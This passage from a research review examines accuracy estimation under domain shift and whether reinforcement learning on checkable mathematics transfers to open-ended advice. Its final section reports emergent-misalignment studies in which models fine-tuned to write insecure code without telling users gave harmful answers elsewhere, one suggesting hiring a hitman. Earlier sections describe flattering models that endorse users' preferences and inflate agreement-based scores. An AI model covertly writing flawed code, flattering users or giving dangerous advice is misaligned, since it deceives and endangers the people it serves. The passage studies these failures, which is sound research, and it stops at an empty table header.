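| CIFAR-10.2 photographs | Yes | 3.93 | 4.35 |
| Later satellite images | Yes | 1.30 | 1.53 |
| Tissue from a new hospital | No | 5.47 | 11.93 |
| Wildlife photographs from new cameras | No | 4.95 | 12.12 |

An advantage of the agreement method is that, in these experiments, a developer could see without labels when the estimate was unreliable, because agreement rates were scattered whenever accuracies were. But this is an observed pattern, and Baek and colleagues say there was no prior reason to expect it.

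The method also needs models that make different mistakes. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) tested it on small language models, including GPT-2, fine-tuned to answer questions and classify text. Copies that differed only in the order of their training data agreed too often on new text, and the estimates were off by 10% to 15% of the true score on average. Starting each copy with a different random final layer reduced the average error to between 3% and 12%.

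### Sets of answers with a stated chance of being right

*Conformal prediction* gives a set of possible answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability. Suppose we have 1,000 multiple-choice problems with an answer key and want a probability of 90%. We record the probability that the model gave to the right option for each problem, sort these from highest to lowest, and take the 901st as the cut-off. If the cut-off is 0.15, the set for a new question contains every option to which the model gives at least 0.15. The new question's right answer is equally likely to take any of the 1,001 places in the ranking, so the set contains it at least 90% of the time.

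This argument fails if the new question comes from another distribution. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains the failure with two groups of inputs, one harder than the other. In the earlier archive of 800 easy and 200 hard problems, the cut-off might capture the right answer for 97% of the easy problems and 62% of the hard ones, or 90% overall. On an exam with 20% easy and 80% hard problems, the same cut-off would capture the right answer for only 69%.

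Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, restore the 90% by giving each source problem its importance weight. Here the weights are ¼ for an easy problem and 4 for a hard one. The cut-off then falls until the problems it captures carry 90% of the total weight, where the total includes the weight of the new question. This is a real guarantee in a new domain, but it requires covariate shift, correct weights, and source problems that cover the target. It also makes less efficient use of the data. A common formula for the effective sample size is

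$$\frac{(\sum_i w_i)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2} = \frac{(800 \times \tfrac14 + 200 \times 4)^2}{800 \times \tfrac1{16} + 200 \times 16} \approx 308$$

so the 1,000 problems are worth about 308 equally weighted ones.

Tibshirani and colleagues tried this on measurements of aircraft wing noise, artificially changing the mix of test conditions. Ordinary intervals contained the true value 82.2% of the time, below the intended 90%. Coverage rose to 90.8% with the correct weights, and to 91.0% when they estimated the weights by training a classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs.

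Such a classifier would separate mathematics from advice perfectly. If a new question carries more than 10% of the total weight, the set has to contain every possible answer to reach 90%. A request for advice would carry all the weight, because the mathematics problems have none in the target domain, so the set would include every possible answer.

Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) adapted the method to language models in *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models*. They used six-option multiple-choice questions in 17 subjects and treated each subject as a domain, which gave 272 pairs of source and target. For several of their 16 models, ordinary conformal sets fell short of 90% coverage in more than half of the pairs. Their method calculates weights from a numerical summary of each question's meaning and caps the new question's weight at the largest weight of any source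 question. This raised median coverage for every model and made the sets only modestly larger.

With the weight limited, the guaranteed coverage is 90% minus a term for how differently the model's scores behave in the two domains. Nobody can calculate that term without target labels, and between mathematics and advice it could be large enough to reduce the guarantee to zero. Lin and colleagues also point out that open-ended answers would need new scoring and evaluation methods.

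### Why every estimator needs an assumption

Garg and colleagues prove that without assumptions about the classifier, no estimator can work for every kind of change between domains. Even unlimited source labels and target inputs determine target accuracy only if they also determine the target's labelling rule. In general, estimating an arbitrary model's target accuracy is therefore as hard as finding the best possible model.

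Their example uses two bell curves, but a clinic can illustrate the same point. Suppose that half of its patients have flu, and that 90% of patients with flu cough, compared with 30% of the others. A classifier that diagnoses flu in everyone who coughs is right 80% of the time. The next month, 84% of patients cough.

If there is an epidemic, 90% of patients now have flu, and the classifier is right 88% of the time. If instead the clinic has started to admit more people with coughs, the chance that a coughing patient has flu is still 75%, and the classifier is right 77% of the time. The unlabelled data are the same in both cases, so no estimator based on them can give the correct accuracy for both.

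The two rules from the third section raise the same problem for advice, because the data can't show whether an estimated accuracy is the share of answers that are right or the share that the grader would accept.

These methods also assume that the source score is accurate. Talwar (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Evaluability*, studies what an evaluator can learn if the model may already have trained on the test problems. An evaluator who sees only the model's answers to those problems can estimate its accuracy reliably only if a fairly small number of inputs make up most of the distribution. In Talwar's example, a transit agency's chatbot gets the same question about monthly passes repeatedly, and a memorised answer is still a good one. New competition problems don't repeat in this way, so a model could score 82% on familiar problems and much less on new ones. Every estimate that starts from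 the 82% would then be too high.

### When a better source score means a worse target score

Sometimes the line relating source and target accuracy slopes downwards. In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) retrained the last layer of ten existing networks on the tissue images for up to ten passes through the data. With more passes, source accuracy tended to rise slightly while target accuracy fell. They also found inverse relationships, to varying extents, in four of five other datasets.

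This happens because a feature that helps in one domain can mislead in the other. If cows usually stand on grass in the source photographs and on sand in the target ones, a model that relies more on the background will do better in the source and worse in the target. Earlier studies may have missed the inverse pattern because of how they chose their models. When Teney and colleagues plotted only the networks trained for ten passes, and put all ten starting networks on one graph, the pattern disappeared. A developer who always keeps the saved copy with the best source score could discard the copies that do best in the target domain.

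Wrong labels can have the same effect. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, trained over 400 networks on satellite images in which the type of object was correlated with the region of the world. When the labels were clean, networks with higher source accuracy also had higher target accuracy. When many labels were randomly wrong, higher source accuracy went with lower target accuracy among networks that had fitted every training label. To memorise a wrong label, a network has to use irrelevant details of the image, and those details change in the target domain. Networks that hadn't fitted all of the wrong labels still showed the positive relationship, but more weakly.

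In a simulation with a constant rate of wrong labels, larger training sets raised source accuracy but lowered target accuracy, because they contained more errors to memorise. Faulty programs that pass their tests are also mislabelled, but these experiments used classifiers and random label errors, so they don't establish whether such programs affect RLVR in the same way.

### Confidence and agreement in current language models

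Developers now use similar signals to decide which of a language model's answers people need to check. *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (2026) tests a component that predicts whether an answer is correct. On new questions from the datasets used to train the component, 95% of the answers it accepted were right. On unfamiliar datasets, with the same cut-off, this fell to 88%. The language model's accuracy also fell, from 81% to 65%. A stricter cut-off could bring the figure for accepted answers back to 95%, but the component would then accept only about a fifth of all answers, and finding that cut-off required labelled answers from the new datasets.

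*Zero-Shot Confidence Estimation for Small LLMs* (2026) suggests that trained estimators of this kind become unreliable because they learn which kinds of question are easy, and this knowledge doesn't carry over to other kinds. The average probability of the words in the model's own answer remained more reliable.

Agreement between repeated answers can improve on those probabilities. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) uses this agreement to adjust a model's confidence without labels. When the adjustment was derived from one group of languages and tested on another, the typical gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.08, compared with 0.14 for the unadjusted probabilities. According to the paper, such a shift voids the method's formal guarantee. The test was also mild in one respect, because it used mathematics problems, which have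 the same answer in every language.

Consistency can also help to compare models. *Evaluating LLMs Without Oracle Feedback* (2025) calculates the ratio of consistent to inconsistent answers. For GPT-3.5, this ratio correlated with accuracy at 0.93. But choosing the most accurate of four models by this ratio alone succeeded only 60% of the time.

Models can be consistently wrong. In *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026) gave finance questions to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, then reworded the questions, translated them or reordered the options. Of the wrong answers, 60% scored at least 0.8 out of 1 for consistency. Keeping only the consistent answers reduced the error rate from 8.7% to 5.8%. Using both models didn't solve the problem, because both were consistently wrong on 159 items. If their mistakes had been independent, they would have shared only about 45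 errors of any kind.

Other tests also show that models share errors. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by three models and found that their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. The usual range for human forecasters is 0.1 to 0.3. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models make more similar errors, so agreement may become a worse guide to accuracy as models improve.

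Agreement between models is still evidence of correctness in some settings. *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (2026) looked at cases where two models agreed on whether a summary contained unsupported claims, but the dataset's human label differed. Human adjudicators sided with the models in 71% of these cases on one dataset and 87% on another, so some apparent model errors in such tests are errors in the labels. But the adjudicators could check each summary against its source text, and advice has no equivalent text to check against.

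Agreement between models is harder to interpret when people disagree. *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (2026) measures agreement on a reading task. One human reader scored 0.040 with other readers, and no model scored above 0.047 with the readers. Pairs of frontier models scored 0.164 with each other, about four times the score between readers. An estimator that treated agreement as a sign of accuracy would rate these models highly on a question on which the readers disagreed.

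### Applying the estimators to advice

To use ATC on the question about the mother who has fallen, a developer first needs a confidence score for the whole reply. *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (2025) describes the usual approach, which combines the probabilities of the reply's tokens and adjusts for length. But a model can word the same recommendation in many ways, so a low probability may reflect only the choice of words.

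Suppose the developer groups replies by what they recommend. If the model recommends unpaid leave half the time and a paid carer the other half, its confidence in each is 0.5, below the cut-off of 0.64 from the mathematics. ATC therefore counts either reply as wrong, even if both recommendations are good. If the model instead endorses whatever the user already seems to want, with a confidence of 0.95, ATC counts every such reply as right.

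Agreement has the same two weaknesses. Two models that always advise well agree only half the time if they choose at random between two good recommendations, while two models that always endorse the user's preference agree nearly all the time. If a group of flattering models agrees more often on advice than on mathematics, the agreement line predicts that they are better at advice. The points may also lie neatly on a line, and then the method's warning sign wouldn't appear.

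Adding models helps only if some of them don't share the bias, as with averaging reward models. The papers on correlated errors tested models on factual questions and forecasts, not flattery, but they give little reason to assume that models from different companies make independent mistakes.

Accuracy-on-the-line can predict a model's score on advice only if there are already trustworthy advice scores for a range of other models. Correlations between released models' benchmark scores can provide something similar, as long as the benchmark for the target domain measures how good the advice is.

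### Flagging unusual requests

Confidence and agreement can still help people decide which outputs to check. *GEM* (2025), a paper about AI agents that operate graphical interfaces, describes two signs that an input is unlike the training data. One is that the model gives even its most likely outputs a low probability, and the other is that it spreads probability widely across several outputs. When a model gives advice, a wide spread could also mean that several replies are good, so a flag is a reason to check the reply but doesn't show that it is bad.

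A domain classifier can flag unusual requests without using the model's answers. If it compared requests for advice with an archive of competition mathematics, it would flag all of them, so the flag would be useless. Comparing new requests with earlier requests for advice whose replies people had already reviewed would be more informative. The classifier would then flag the requests for which the reviews provide the least information.

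Inconsistent answers are also worth checking first. In Zhang and colleagues' finance tests, the odds of an error were about eight times as high among inconsistent answers as among consistent ones. For a new domain, they recommend labelling a small sample to measure how many errors remain among the consistent answers before relying on the filter. This requires labels from the target domain, as do methods that combine a few labels with many unlabelled examples, such as the one in *Evaluating multiple models using labeled and unlabeled data* (2025).

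## Training experiments that measure transfer from checkable tasks to open-ended ones

To measure transfer, researchers can train a model on checkable tasks, give it open-ended requests before and after the training, and test whether a judge model prefers the later replies. They need the judge because no estimator can show how good a model's advice is without judgments of that advice. A positive result is an observed transfer, the weakest of the three kinds of claim. Comparing several such experiments also shows how much the size of the transfer varies.

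Many comparisons of RLVR with reward-model training change both the prompts and the source of the reward, so if a model then converses better, nobody can tell which change was responsible. Yin and colleagues varied the two separately.

### Separating the prompts from the reward

Yin and colleagues drew 5,000 prompts from each of three collections: competition mathematics problems, web questions with reference answers (mostly from science and engineering), and open-ended chat requests, such as one for affordable places to stay in Hong Kong.

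A program checked the final answers in mathematics, and a small language model checked the answers to the web questions. The alternative was a reward model, which used no reference answers and could also score the chat replies.

Every run used PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and made 15 passes through its prompts. The main starting point was Qwen3-4B-Base, a *base model*, which means it was trained to predict text but not yet to act as an assistant.

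Yin and colleagues measured conversational ability with two benchmarks. AlpacaEval 2 has 805 requests, and a judge model compares each reply with one from GPT-4 Turbo. The score is the percentage of comparisons the tested model wins, adjusted for the length of its replies. Arena-Hard works similarly, with 500 requests and an older version of GPT-4 as the opponent. The table also gives accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems.

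| Training of Qwen3-4B-Base | MATH500 | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Mathematics with a checker | 79.8 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Chat with a reward model | 79.2 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

Both optimists and sceptics about transfer can cite these results. Mathematics training raised the AlpacaEval score by 25.6 points using no chat prompts or information about human preferences. But chat training raised it by 56.9 points, so the gain from mathematics training was only 45% as large. On Arena-Hard, it was 71% as large as the gain from chat training.

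In the other direction, chat training raised MATH500 scores by 7.6 points, almost as much as the 8.2 points from mathematics training, although only 4.4% of the chat prompts were about mathematics or statistics. Yin and colleagues suggest that a strong reward model may have learned something about correct reasoning.

Training on more checkable tasks doesn't seem to close the gap in chat performance. General-Reasoner-4B, a model of the same size trained on 46 times as many web questions, scored 30.3 on AlpacaEval and 65.0 on Arena-Hard. A model trained with a reward model on only 1,000 chat prompts scored 34.8 on AlpacaEval.

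### Which of the two mattered

This table gives the AlpacaEval scores for each combination of prompts and reward.

| Prompts | Checker | Reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 29.9 | 34.3 |
| Web questions | 35.1 | 47.8 |
| Chat | not possible | 61.2 |

Switching to the reward model added only 4.4 points on mathematics prompts. Replies to a competition problem differ mainly in correctness, so a reward model has little else to score. The same switch added 12.7 points on the web questions, where explanations can vary more in quality. With the reward model, the score rose further as the prompts became more open-ended.

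This result is discouraging for the hope of training models to give good advice through mathematics alone. A good reply to the question about the mother who has fallen might ask what the mother wants, or notice that the user sounds exhausted. A model has no chance to do either when it solves a competition problem, so rewarding its solution can't encourage these behaviors.

The size of the reward model mattered less. When Yin and colleagues repeated the chat training with two smaller reward models, the AlpacaEval scores fell to 54.0 and 53.5, still far above any score achieved with a checker. Arena-Hard scores rose slightly.

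Training on an even mix of mathematics and chat prompts, with the reward model scoring all responses, worked well, reaching 78.6 on MATH500 and 54.0 on AlpacaEval. Developers could use this mix in practice, but half of its prompts come from chat, the target domain.

### Longer replies, and a different judge

Judge models often give higher scores to long replies, so length might explain the advantage of chat training. The chat-trained model's median reply on AlpacaEval was 729 tokens, compared with about 440 for the models trained with a checker. The AlpacaEval score already adjusts for length. On Arena-Hard, a correction for length and formatting lowered the chat-trained model's score from 79.4 to 77.0 and the mathematics-trained model's from 64.2 to 62.8, which narrowed the gap between them by only one point.

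Changing the judge had a much larger effect. The main results use Qwen2-72B-Instruct, an open model from 2024, as the judge. When Gemini 3.8 Flash judged the same replies, the models ranked in the same order, but the mathematics-trained model's AlpacaEval score fell from 29.9 to 8.9 and the chat-trained model's from 61.2 to 21.9, which narrowed the gap between them from 31 points to 13. Yin and colleagues had Gemini judge three trained models but not the base model, so we don't know how much of the original 25.6-point gain would remain with Gemini as the judge.

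### What did the mathematics training teach?

Part of the gain may come from learning to end a reply. On Arena-Hard, 25.6% of the base model's replies ran until they hit the 4,096-token limit, compared with 3.2% after mathematics training. Such replies presumably lose almost every comparison. If all of the base model's unfinished replies lost, it won about 36% of the comparisons in which it finished, and learning to stop would explain roughly 9 of the 38 points gained on Arena-Hard. Other simple habits, such as not inventing a new question after answering the one asked, could explain more.

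The timing fits this idea but doesn't prove it. After one pass through the mathematics prompts, MATH500 had gained 4 points, while the AlpacaEval score had fallen slightly, to 3.0. By the fifth pass AlpacaEval had jumped to 27.2, and the next ten passes added less than 3 points. This looks like something the model learned once, but MATH500 had also nearly levelled off by the fifth pass, so the AlpacaEval score might have followed the MATH500 score.

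A better test starts from a model that can already hold a conversation. Yin and colleagues applied the same mathematics training to an 8-billion-parameter base model, a Qwen model they had chat-trained themselves, and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which its developers had already trained as an assistant. The table shows how many points each score changed.

| Starting model | MATH500 | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
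|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | +8.2 | +25.6 | +37.7 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | +14.0 | +21.4 | +23.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | +3.2 | +2.5 | +1.2 |
| Qwen3-4B after chat training | +1.2 | −9.0 | +0.8 |

Only base models made large gains. Llama's chat scores barely changed, but its mathematics also improved less, so it had less improvement to transfer. The model that already had chat training improved on some benchmarks and got worse on others.

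The last two rows are the relevant ones for a developer deciding whether more mathematics training will improve advice, because people ask finished assistants for advice, not base models. The effect would also be hard to predict from the mathematics score, since the 8-billion-parameter model gained more than the smaller base model on MATH500 but less on both chat benchmarks.

### When the other tasks have answer keys

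Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) found in *Breaking Barriers* that reinforcement learning raised accuracy by an average of 2.87 points in the domains it covered and lowered it by an average of 3.19 points elsewhere. They compared 18 released models with the models each was trained from, using 16 benchmarks in mathematics, programming and what they call knowledge-intensive reasoning, which includes medical, legal and financial questions. All 16 benchmarks have answer keys.

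Neither average describes a typical model well. Outside the training domains, six of the 18 models improved, and the changes ranged from a loss of 27.9 points to a gain of 24.3. Within the training domains, eight models got worse. The average gain comes entirely from two programming models, and without them the average change is −0.2 points. One of the two passed 0.5% of the problems in MBPP, a set of simple programming tasks, before training and 76.8% afterwards. It probably had to learn to write answers that the tests would accept, much as Qwen3-4B-Base had to learn to stop generating text.

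Released models also differ in their training data and methods, so Hu and colleagues ran their own experiment. They trained three copies of a small reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, on 40,000 mathematics problems, 40,000 programming problems and 40,000 knowledge questions respectively. The mathematics copy gained 3.1 points on mathematics and lost 1.8 points elsewhere, and the gap between these two changes widened as training went on.

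The loss was uneven across benchmarks. The mathematics copy improved slightly on six of the seven programming benchmarks. On the knowledge benchmarks, it gained a point or two on questions about medical research and on checking statements against tables, and its legal score hardly changed. It lost about 3 points on medical exam questions and 7 on financial ones. Testing it only on questions about medical research would have suggested that transfer had succeeded.

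Hu and colleagues explain the pattern by the structure of the reasoning. Mathematics and programming both proceed by fixed logical steps, while a legal question calls for interpretation. To support this, they had one language model solve problems from each domain and another label each step as, for example, planning, calculating or checking. They then measured how much the mix of steps differed between domains. The divergence was 0.18 between mathematics and programming, 0.29 between mathematics and the knowledge questions, and 0.69 between programming and the knowledge questions.

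A measure like this would be valuable if it predicted transfer, since it needs no target labels. But it gives the same distance in both directions between two domains, while transfer differed by direction. The copy trained on knowledge questions improved at mathematics, but the copy trained on mathematics got worse on knowledge questions. Three domains also give only three distances, too few to test a prediction.

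One of Hu and colleagues' additional runs goes against the general conclusion. Starting from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, mathematics training added 6.5 points on mathematics and 1.4 points on other tasks, and both gains were statistically significant. Hu and colleagues emphasize that the gap of about 5 points between these gains resembles the one in the main run, but the sign of the change on other tasks matters more for judging whether mathematics training helps or harms them.

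### The same model as a success and a failure

Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025), in *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*, tested the conversational ability of released models that other teams had trained on mathematics. They concluded that skills from checkable domains don't naturally transfer to everyday tasks such as planning meals or outlining an essay.

One of those models, SimpleRL-Zoo, is a version of Qwen2.5-7B trained on mathematics by reinforcement learning. Bhaskar and colleagues also report scores for the base model and for a version they trained on about 7,500 chat prompts with a reward model. Taken together, the three models' results are much like those of Yin and colleagues. WildBench, the first benchmark in the table, scores replies to real users' requests on a scale from −100 to 100, where 0 means the replies are about as good as GPT-4's.

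| Benchmark | Base model | Mathematics with a checker | Chat with a reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildBench | −65.8 | 4.9 | 22.2 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 4.5 | 35.4 | 54.0 |
| Arena-Hard 2 | 2.0 | 8.5 | 10.8 |
| Creative writing | 39.1 | 53.2 | 54.0 |

On creative writing, the mathematics-trained model nearly matched the chat-trained one. It also beat the 49.8 scored by the assistant that Qwen's developers made from the same base model. It came close to that assistant on AlpacaEval but was 17 points behind it on WildBench. The two training runs used different data and settings, so this comparison is less controlled than the one by Yin and colleagues. Still, whether SimpleRL-Zoo counts as a failure depends on whether we compare it with a model trained for conversation or with its own starting point.

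Bhaskar and colleagues wanted to show that writing out a long chain of reasoning before replying, a technique from mathematics training, also helps with conversation if the reward comes from conversation. Their reward model scores only the reply. In paired runs from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with the same prompts and reward model, adding the reasoning raised the WildBench score from 42.0 to 50.4 and the AlpacaEval score from 45.6 to 58.7. So reasoning before answering can help with open-ended requests, but these models learned to use it by training on such requests.

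### Imitation and reinforcement learning

The way a model learns mathematics can matter more for transfer than how well it learns it. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) trained two versions of Qwen3-14B-Base on 47,000 mathematics problems. One learned by reinforcement learning, with a reward for correct final answers. The other learned to imitate a larger model's worked solutions, excluding those with wrong answers. The table shows accuracy in percent.

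| Benchmark | Before training | Reinforcement learning | Imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (MATH500) | 60.4 | 87.8 | 85.0 |
| Conversational questions about a passage (CoQA) | 10.0 | 28.2 | 1.7 |
| Common sense about time (MC-TACO) | 67.7 | 74.0 | 38.2 |
| Following testable instructions (IFEval) | 69.2 | 70.0 | 42.3 |
| Telling facts from inventions (HaluEval) | 35.7 | 40.7 | 2.3 |

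The two versions are less than 3 points apart on MATH500, but one improved on all four other benchmarks while the second got much worse on all of them. A developer would have had almost no warning of this from the MATH500 scores. In theory, models with similar source scores can behave very differently in the target domain, and here ordinary training methods produced such a pair.

Some of these scores probably reflect the form of the answers more than their content. The imitating model scored 2.3% at telling facts from inventions, which is far worse than guessing, so it was probably not answering in the form the test requires. The base model's 10% on CoQA may have the same cause.

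That low starting score affects Huan and colleagues' main measure, the *transferability index*. The index is a model's average relative gain on other tasks divided by its average relative gain on mathematics. The version trained by reinforcement learning has an index of 29% on the four non-mathematical benchmarks in the table. CoQA's rise from 10.0 to 28.2 counts as a gain of 182%, which is nearly nine tenths of the four benchmarks' combined relative gain. Without CoQA, the index would be about 5%.

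Huan and colleagues calculated the same index for released models. On these non-reasoning tasks, it was positive for five of the six models trained by reinforcement learning and negative for all nine trained by imitation. SimpleRL-Zoo is one of the five, with an index of 11%, although Bhaskar and colleagues count it as a failure of transfer. Yin and colleagues also trained Qwen3-4B-Base to imitate 5,000 worked mathematics solutions. It then scored 5.2 on AlpacaEval and 25.5 on Arena-Hard, almost the same as before.

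Reinforcement learning seems to do less damage because it changes the model less. Huan and colleagues measured how far each method moved the model's word probabilities from those of the base model. On IFEval's instructions, the Kullback–Leibler divergence was 0.019 after reinforcement learning and 0.283 after one form of imitation. They also asked the models for an email telling a boss that the user is quitting. Reinforcement learning changed the ranking of 14 tokens in the output, while imitation changed 158, many of them words like "Wait" and "Alternatively" that belong in a mathematics solution.

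A small change explains why a model keeps its old abilities but is no reason to expect new ones. The version with the tiny divergence gained 0.8 points on IFEval.

### Why the results differ

The four papers differ more in their conclusions than in their data, and the starting model accounts for much of the difference. Yin and colleagues, Huan and colleagues, and SimpleRL-Zoo found large gains when they trained base models. Hu and colleagues found small losses in controlled runs on a model that had already learned long-form reasoning. When trained on mathematics, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct gained 1 to 3 points on the two chat benchmarks in Yin and colleagues' experiments, and an average of 1.4 points on tasks outside mathematics in Hu and colleagues' experiments.

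The type of benchmark probably matters too. Mathematics training teaches no medical facts or financial rules, so there is little reason for it to raise scores on questions that depend on them. On general requests, a judge model comparing two replies may give the higher score to one that is clear, complete and well organised, and mathematics training can plausibly improve those qualities. The question about the mother requires both factual knowledge and a clear, complete answer, so a reply could be clearer after mathematics training and still be wrong about who qualifies for unpaid leave.

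These explanations are tentative because the studies differ in several ways at once. An experiment could help separate the explanations by training one model on the same problems before and after it becomes an assistant, and testing it each time on both kinds of benchmark. Yin and colleagues came closest to this when they reversed the order of mathematics and chat training, but they tested open-ended replies only on the two chat benchmarks.

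### Making open-ended tasks checkable

If training on mathematics doesn't improve open-ended work enough, developers can try to make the open-ended task itself checkable. In *Extending RLVR to Open-Ended Tasks via Verifiable Multiple-Choice Reformulation*, Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2025) do this with data in which someone has already marked one of two replies as better. They show the model the request and both replies in random order and ask which is better. A program then checks whether the model picked the letter of the reply marked as better.

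Training on these questions alone made the model's own replies very short. Zhang and colleagues therefore added about 1,000 ordinary prompts scored by a reward model, at a tenth of the weight. Compared with training on the reward model alone, the combined method raised the average over seven benchmarks by 3.3 points for one reasoning model and 2.3 for another. A model without built-in reasoning gained 0.5 points on average, and its AlpacaEval score fell.

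Training the model to judge replies also made it better at writing them, which is a kind of transfer. But the requests were open-ended from the start, and the answers marked correct came from preferences. "Verifiable" here means only that a program can compare the model's choice with the recorded one. If the recorded choices favour flattery, the checker reinforces that error, just as a reward model would.

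Another approach compares the model's reply with a reference reply. Bhaskar and colleagues report results for BLEUBERI, a method that bases its reward on BLEU, which measures how many short word sequences two texts share. A Qwen2.5-7B model trained this way scored 29.5 on AlpacaEval and −6.5 on WildBench. SimpleRL-Zoo, which started from the same base model and was trained only on mathematics, did better on both. Word overlap is a poor reward for advice, because a good reply that makes a different recommendation from the reference will share few of its phrases.

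A rubric avoids this by listing what a good reply should do. For the question about the mother, it might require that the reply ask about savings, mention alternatives to quitting and avoid assuming that the brother will help. A language model then checks the reply against each point. Bhaskar and colleagues also tested a model trained with rubrics written by a language model. On the four benchmarks in the SimpleRL-Zoo table, it scored between 0.4 and 4.5 points higher than the assistant it started from. The method still doesn't supply a standard for good advice, because whoever writes the rubric has to decide what good advice is.

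All of these methods train on open-ended requests, so their gains aren't evidence that skill at mathematics carries over to giving advice. If anything, the work put into them suggests that developers don't expect training on mathematics alone to be enough.

### A win is not a correct answer

Nearly all the experiments on conversation use a judge model's preference as the outcome, so the results depend on the choice of judge and its instructions, as the change to Gemini showed. In another example, Bhaskar and colleagues trained a Llama model with a weaker reward model. The Llama model's AlpacaEval score rose from 29.7 to 43.3, while its WildBench score fell from −1.6 to −5.9. Both benchmarks use a judge model to compare replies with those of a version of GPT-4, but WildBench gives the judge a checklist for each request.

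The chat-trained models also have an advantage that has little to do with the quality of their advice. Their training rewards replies that a model of human preferences scores highly, and the benchmarks use another model to choose the better reply. If both models overrate confident reassurance, training will produce more of it and raise the benchmark score. Such shared errors could explain some of the gap in results between mathematics training and chat training, but win rates alone aren't enough to determine how much.

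A win rate is also relative. If a user asks whether to leave work to care for their mother, and both the trained model and GPT-4 Turbo tell them to resign tomorrow, one reply still wins even though both are bad. To use the bounds for text, we need the probability that a reply is acceptable, and a win rate of 61% is compatible with almost any such probability. Hoeffding's inequality does apply to a raw win rate over AlpacaEval's 805 requests, and gives a margin of about 4.8 points if those requests are drawn at random from the requests of interest. But that margin covers only the error in estimating how often this judge prefers the model's replies to GPT-4 Turbo's.

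## Experiments where success on the training task came with worse behaviour elsewhere

A guarantee that depends only on the source score has to hold for every model that reaches that score, so a single model with an excellent score and bad behaviour elsewhere refutes it. The argument from two rules gave a hypothetical example of such a model, and researchers have also trained real ones. Some of these required harmful training data and others required faulty checkers, but the mildest case, which is also the closest to advice, required neither.

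### Insecure code and unrelated questions

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o to write insecure code without telling the user it was insecure. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. They called this effect *emergent misalignment*, where "misaligned" means acting against what the model's developers and users intend.

*Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) describes a model trained on 6,000 coding requests that didn't mention security, each answered with code that contained a security flaw and no comments. In one example, the code copies a file as requested, then lets everyone with access to the computer alter the copy. This code would pass a test that checked only whether the file was copied. After training, the model wrote insecure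 code for more than 80% of new requests.

They then asked the model eight open questions many times. A judge model scored each answer for harm, and they discarded incoherent answers. The trained model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, compared with 0% for the original GPT-4o. The rate was about 50% for a trained version of the newer GPT-4.1. In one of the eight questions, a user said they had had enough of their husband and asked what to do, and one answer suggested hiring a hitman.

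Three comparison groups help to narrow down the cause:

- Models trained on secure code for similar requests.
- Models trained to comply with harmful requests.
- Models trained on the same insecure code, but with requests that explicitly asked for it, for example for teaching.

None of the three showed similar misalignment. The last group learned from the same code as the misaligned models, so a test of the code alone would probably not distinguish the two groups. Betley and colleagues suggest that the intent behind the answers matters more than their content. Giving flawed code to a trusting user implies a worse character than giving it to a teacher does.

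A model trained on bad code could learn only to write bad code, without becoming misaligned elsewhere. *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (Soligo et al., 2026) found that a narrow solution of this kind exists, but reaching it required adding a penalty to the training. Training otherwise favoured the broadly misaligned solution, which fitted the training data better and was more robust to small changes.

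### How often it happens

The 20% figure probably overstates the effect, because the researchers picked the eight questions after seeing which produced interesting answers. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the rate was 6% on 48 questions chosen in advance. They repeated the experiment on 12 open models, training each twice on insecure code and twice on secure code. Only two models, both with more than 200 billion parameters, were significantly more misaligned after insecure code in both runs. Another three were significantly more misaligned in only one run.

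Training on reckless medical advice had a much stronger effect, and all 12 models became misaligned. This training data is closer to the test questions, which also concern harm and safety. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports misalignment rates of 27% to 35% on unrelated prompts after training on bad medical, financial or sports advice.

Few developers would knowingly train on such data, and small amounts may not matter. Betley and colleagues cite a follow-up in which the effect appeared only when at least 75% of the code examples were insecure. However, in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) trained models on real answers to chemistry questions from a public forum. Even the most upvoted answers caused some misalignment, though less than the most downvoted ones.

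Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) report the broadest test so far in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*. They trained eight open models on each of 13 harmful datasets, then measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and sycophancy, leaving out test questions from the same domain as the training data. Their score is the rise in a behaviour as a share of the largest rise possible. For example, a model that deceives in 50% of its answers before training and 70% afterwards scores 0.4, because deception rose by 20 percentage points out of a possible 50. They also tested each model on three checkable benchmarks, one each for science questions, school mathematics and instructions with testable constraints. The table gives averages over the 13 datasets, with the last two columns in percentage points.

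| Model | Rise in bad behaviour | Change on checkable benchmarks | Change in share of coherent answers |
|---|---|---|---|
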